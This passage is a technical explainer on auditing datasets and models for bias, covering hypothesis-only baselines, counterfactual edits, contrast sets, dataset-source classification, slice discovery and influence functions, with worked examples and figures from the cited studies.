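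The correct label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

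The clues come from shortcuts the workers took. To write something definitely true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. To write something possibly true, they added a detail or a purpose, so "tall" and "because" suggest a neutral pair. "Nobody" and "sleeping" suggest contradiction, and so does "cat", probably because many captions describe dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample caption was about two dogs in a field and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors."

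Gururangan and colleagues found these words by computing *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose "sleeping" occurs in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, about 0.33% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing "sleeping". If the actual figure is 0.9%, the ratio of actual to expected is 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. The researchers added 100 to every count so that very rare words wouldn't dominate the list. An auditor could use the same formula on past hiring decisions to find words, such as "women's", that are associated with rejection.

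These clues make models look better than they are. The researchers divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Even 72.7% is far above chance, so the model was also using the premise.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will remain in entailments and neutral pairs and become a clue to those labels instead. Each example is correct, so checking them one by one wouldn't reveal the bias.

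The same test works on records about people. An auditor could train a classifier to predict a lender's past decisions from applicants' names alone. If the classifier beats the baseline, either the lender treated applicants differently based on their names, or applicants with different names also differed in income and debts. To tell which, the auditor can train one classifier on the financial details and another on those details plus the name, then check whether the name still improves the predictions.

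*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar faults in datasets written by language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one language model's text also did much better on other models' text than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways. This matters for audits in which language models write the test résumés, such as Yashwant and colleagues'.

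### Edits that change the right answer

Researchers can also edit an example so that a different answer becomes correct, instead of hiding part of it. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to do this for about 2,500 film reviews and 2,500 SNLI pairs. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The first two rows of the table show one of their pairs, and the last row is a demographic swap of the same example.

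| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A woman is cutting something with scissors. | A woman uses a tool. | Entailment |
| Revised premise | A woman is reading something about scissors. | A woman uses a tool. | Contradiction |
| Demographic swap | A man is cutting something with scissors. | A man uses a tool. | Entailment |

Demographic swaps detect models that change their answer when the right answer stays the same, while revisions detect models that keep their answer when the right answer changes. A model that always answers "entailment" would pass every demographic swap but fail on the revised premise.

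Revised labels can be debatable. Someone reading about scissors could also be using another tool, so "neutral" seems at least as good a label here as "contradiction". Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each inference pair and settled any disagreements themselves.

They then trained models on original examples and tested them on both versions. Guessing would score about 50% on the reviews and 33% on the inference pairs.

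| Model | Training data | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 1,700 reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM, a small neural network | 1,700 reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,700 reviews | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 1,670 inference pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% (revised premises) |
| BERT | 500,000 inference pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% (revised premises) |

The linear classifier had learned that "romantic" suggests a positive review and "horror" a negative one. The workers who revised the reviews didn't change such words, because a film's genre doesn't determine whether the reviewer liked it. BERT did much better than the linear classifier on the revised reviews, perhaps because it had already learned from a large amount of other text.

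A classifier that received only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on those with revised premises, less than half of what guessing would achieve. The score is this low because each hypothesis appears with two revised premises, one for each of the other two labels, and the classifier gives every pair with the same hypothesis the same label. If that label was right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revised ones; otherwise it is right for exactly one of them. The classifier's expected score is therefore (1 − 0.69) / 2, or 15.5%. Any model that relies heavily on the hypothesis will lose accuracy on this test, so BERT's large drop suggests that it also relied heavily on the hypothesis.

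### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* is a test example together with slightly altered versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who build a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know best what the dataset is supposed to test. They also recommend writing the edits without looking at any model's answers, since otherwise the set might target one model's weaknesses.

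Researchers made contrast sets of edited test examples for ten datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each edit. All ten models scored lower on the edited examples than on the ordinary test, by 4.6 to 25.7 percentage points. On the four datasets where the researchers also took the test, their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so greater difficulty explains little of the models' drop.

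Gardner and colleagues also report *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every version right. A low score can look worse than it is, because the model has to get several answers right at once. On a dataset of statements about pairs of photographs, the model scored 76.4% on the ordinary test, 61.1% on the edits, and 30.1% on consistency. Each set has about two edits plus the original, so a model with those accuracies and independent errors would get about 28% of the sets fully right.

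Consistency is more informative when it differs from what the accuracies imply. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A program that analyzes sentence structure scored 64.7% on original sentences like these and 46.0% on edited ones. If its errors were independent, it would get both versions right about 30% of the time, but its consistency was 17.3%. It evidently tended to give both versions the same structure, regardless of what followed "with".

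Contrast sets can show that a model has learned the wrong rule, but they can't confirm that it has learned the right rule, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to demographic swaps.

### Objections to training on revised data

Revised examples might also help repair a biased dataset. If "horror" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, the word alone doesn't help a model tell them apart. Adding revised reviews to the training data helped in Kaushik and colleagues' tests on text from other websites. On Amazon product reviews, for example, BERT scored 85.1%, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of ordinary reviews.

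The benefit didn't extend to language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 original and revised pairs, and separately on 8,300 ordinary ones. The two versions were about equally accurate on MultiNLI. The revised data had less variety, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, because each revision repeats most of its original. Huang and colleagues still consider such edits useful for testing models.

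Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on revised examples can make a model perform worse. If every edit changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", only the verb separates the two labels, so a model may learn to ignore everything else and fail when "two children" becomes "three children". In their experiments, a model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55.0% on edits involving negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

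People have habits when they revise sentences, just as they do when they write them from scratch. Workers often created contradictions by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened a clue already in SNLI. Joshi and He tested models on sentences that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Models trained on ordinary data were 63.3% accurate, and those trained on revised data were 55.7% accurate. Anyone who edits a dataset to remove a bias should therefore rerun the partial-input test on the result.

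### Naming the source of an image

Partial-input tests need labels, but many image collections don't have any. In 2011, Torralba and Efros devised a test that needs only the name of the dataset each image came from. They trained a classifier to tell 12 image datasets apart, and it did much better than chance. No classifier could do that if every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world.

Liu and He repeated the experiment with three much larger collections: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain images from across the web. They trained a neural network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the correct source 84.7% of the time, while guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many labeled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

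As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. A network could memorize its training images if there weren't too many, but it scored only about 33% on new ones. The high accuracy on the real collections must therefore come from actual differences between them.

That result doesn't show what the differences are. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to find out by keeping only one kind of information from each image and training a new classifier on it.

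| What remains of each image | Accuracy at naming the source |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Labeled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average color | 48.5% |

These figures overlap, so they don't divide the 82% into separate causes. Captions and outlines, for example, both reveal whether a picture shows a person. But captions contain no pixels, so the caption result is good evidence that the collections differ in subject matter.

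Zeng and colleagues then looked at which objects and phrases were typical of each collection. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, and its pictures are darker. DataComp has more products and logos on plain backgrounds, and the fewest types of object per image. The researchers connect these differences to how each collection was built. YFCC's pictures come from Flickr, where users upload their own photographs, whereas DataComp's creators kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, an older dataset in which most pictures show a single object.

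### Traces of image size

A classifier could also recognize a collection by technical traces that have nothing to do with its contents. Liu and He tested for this by adding noise to the images, blurring them and altering their colors. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that the network was using more than such traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these tests missed the most important trace. The three collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves slight marks that depend on its original size. When the researchers gave trained networks meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp.

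In another experiment, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, leaving only the detail that resizing had destroyed. Networks trained on this residue identified the source 88% to 89% of the time, slightly better than networks trained on the full images. The residue still contains some content, though, because the lost detail includes the edges of objects, and outlines alone were enough for 73% accuracy in Zeng and colleagues' test.

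Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different measure. They compute embeddings with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and sort them into three clusters without using the dataset names. They then match clusters to datasets in the way that gives the highest accuracy. Only 47.0% of the images end up in the right cluster, and they conclude that the collections differ much less in content than earlier work suggested.

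That conclusion goes too far. Clustering finds the most prominent divisions among the images, which might be people, landscapes and products, and the collections could still differ in their proportions of each. A linear probe on the same embeddings identified the source correctly 66.9% of the time. The probe may have used some traces of size, but captions can hardly contain those, and predicting the source from captions was 63.8% accurate. The 85% figure probably overstates the differences in content, and the 47% figure probably understates them.

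Technical traces can still affect fairness. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and others in which a classifier correctly identified the source dataset of brain scans 71.5% of the time. Suppose one hospital treats mostly Black patients and uses its own type of scanner. A network that recognizes the scanner could then produce different results for those patients without detecting anything about their bodies.

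### Finding groups with high error

*Slice discovery* methods cluster embeddings to search for *slices*, small unlabeled groups within a dataset on which models do badly. Comparing whole datasets won't reveal these groups. *Domino* (2022) presents a method that needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models.

1. *Record the errors.* The auditor runs the model on labeled examples and saves its prediction for each.
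2. *Compute embeddings.* A separate model, which places images and text in the same space, turns each example into a vector.
3. *Cluster by content and error together.* A *mixture model* estimates how likely each example is to belong to each cluster. It takes the correct labels and the model's predictions into account as well as the embeddings, so it favors clusters whose members look alike and produce the same kind of mistake.
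4. *Describe each cluster.* Because text and images share a space, the program can look for the phrases that lie closest to a cluster.

The errors matter in the third step because a weak slice may be only part of a natural cluster. Suppose a model misjudges 40% of 200 photographs of women with short hair, and 4% of all other photographs. Ordinary clustering might put these 200 in a cluster of 2,000 portraits, which would contain 80 + 72 = 152 errors. That error rate of 7.6% wouldn't attract much attention.

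*Domino* built 1,235 test cases, each with a known weak slice, to measure how well such methods work. Its method found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Finding no weak slices in a dataset is therefore only limited evidence that it has none. The paper leaves for future work how to better detect slices whose error rates are only slightly raised.

Searching through many clusters can also produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor sorts 5,000 images into 100 clusters of 50, and the model's true error rate is 5% in every one. There is still about a 70% chance that at least one cluster will contain seven or more errors, a rate of 14% or higher. To check for this, the auditor should collect new examples that fit the cluster's description and measure the error rate on those.

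If the slice is real, the next step is to check its training data. The model may have had too few examples from the slice, or many of those examples may be mislabeled, and each problem needs a different fix.

### Tracing an association to its documents

When an association test shows a bias in word embeddings, the auditor may want to know which texts produced it. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* measures a document's contribution as the change in the test's effect size when the embedding is trained without that document. If the effect size is 1.20 with the document and 1.18 without it, the document contributes 0.02.

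Training a new embedding for every document would take far too long, so the method uses *influence functions*, which estimate the result of removing a document without retraining. The general formula is

change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the numbers the model learned, n is the number of training examples, and z is the example to remove. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits an example. ∇L is the slope of the loss on z, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ.

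Suppose a model learns only the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, and L is half the squared distance between the average and a number. For the number 10, the slope is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the average by −6/5, or −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the remaining numbers average 2.5. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

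For word embeddings, the method estimates how the vectors would shift without a given document and recomputes the association score. Repeating this for every document ranks the documents by their effect on the score. In tests on articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, the estimates were close to the results of retraining the embeddings.

A document can rank near the top without being offensive. An accurate article about a hospital where all the nurses are women would strengthen the link between "nurse" and female words. Deleting the article would also remove its other information about hospitals. The ranking is best used to decide which documents a person should read first.

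### When the pattern comes from the embedding model

That method learns its embeddings from the documents under audit. Slice discovery and image clustering instead use an embedding model trained on other data, and that model has its own biases. A pattern in the embeddings may therefore come from the embedding model rather than the dataset.

Saleknia and Sabokrou used a program to increase the resolution of DataComp images without changing what the pictures show. A linear probe on DINOv2's embeddings could tell the new versions from the originals 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who didn't know how the two sets were made might conclude that they showed different things.

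Models that describe images pose the same problem. Suppose a captioning model calls men in white coats "doctors" and women in white coats "nurses". An auditor who counts words in its captions would find few female doctors in a dataset, even one with as many women as men. Zeng and colleagues' analysis of subject matter relies on model-generated captions and object labels, so it could contain such errors.

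The embedding model can also hide a real bias. Slice discovery can't isolate women with short hair if the embeddings don't distinguish them from other women. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that their results depend entirely on the embedding model, which may miss highly specialized content or fine distinctions that were rare in its training data.

Using the same model to build a dataset and to audit it is especially risky. DataComp kept images whose CLIP embeddings matched those of their captions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this favored certain images, such as those containing written words. If CLIP matches images from some countries poorly with their captions, many of those images will already be missing. An auditor who examines DataComp with CLIP will find that the remaining images fit their captions well.

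Two checks can help identify the source of a pattern. Random halves of the same dataset should show no difference. A planted disparity, such as removing half of the women from one copy of the data, should appear in the results at about the right size.

Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model is also useful. Saleknia and Sabokrou got similar clustering results from a larger version of DINOv2 (46.4%) and from ConvNeXt V2 (47.3%), which was trained differently. But two models trained on similar web images may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the bias is in the dataset.

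The most direct check is to have people count a random sample, without using embeddings. If the embeddings suggest that a dataset has few female doctors, the auditor can find pictures of doctors using job titles recorded when the photographs were taken, draw 200 at random, and have people count the women. The resulting percentage would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to confirm or rule out a large imbalance.
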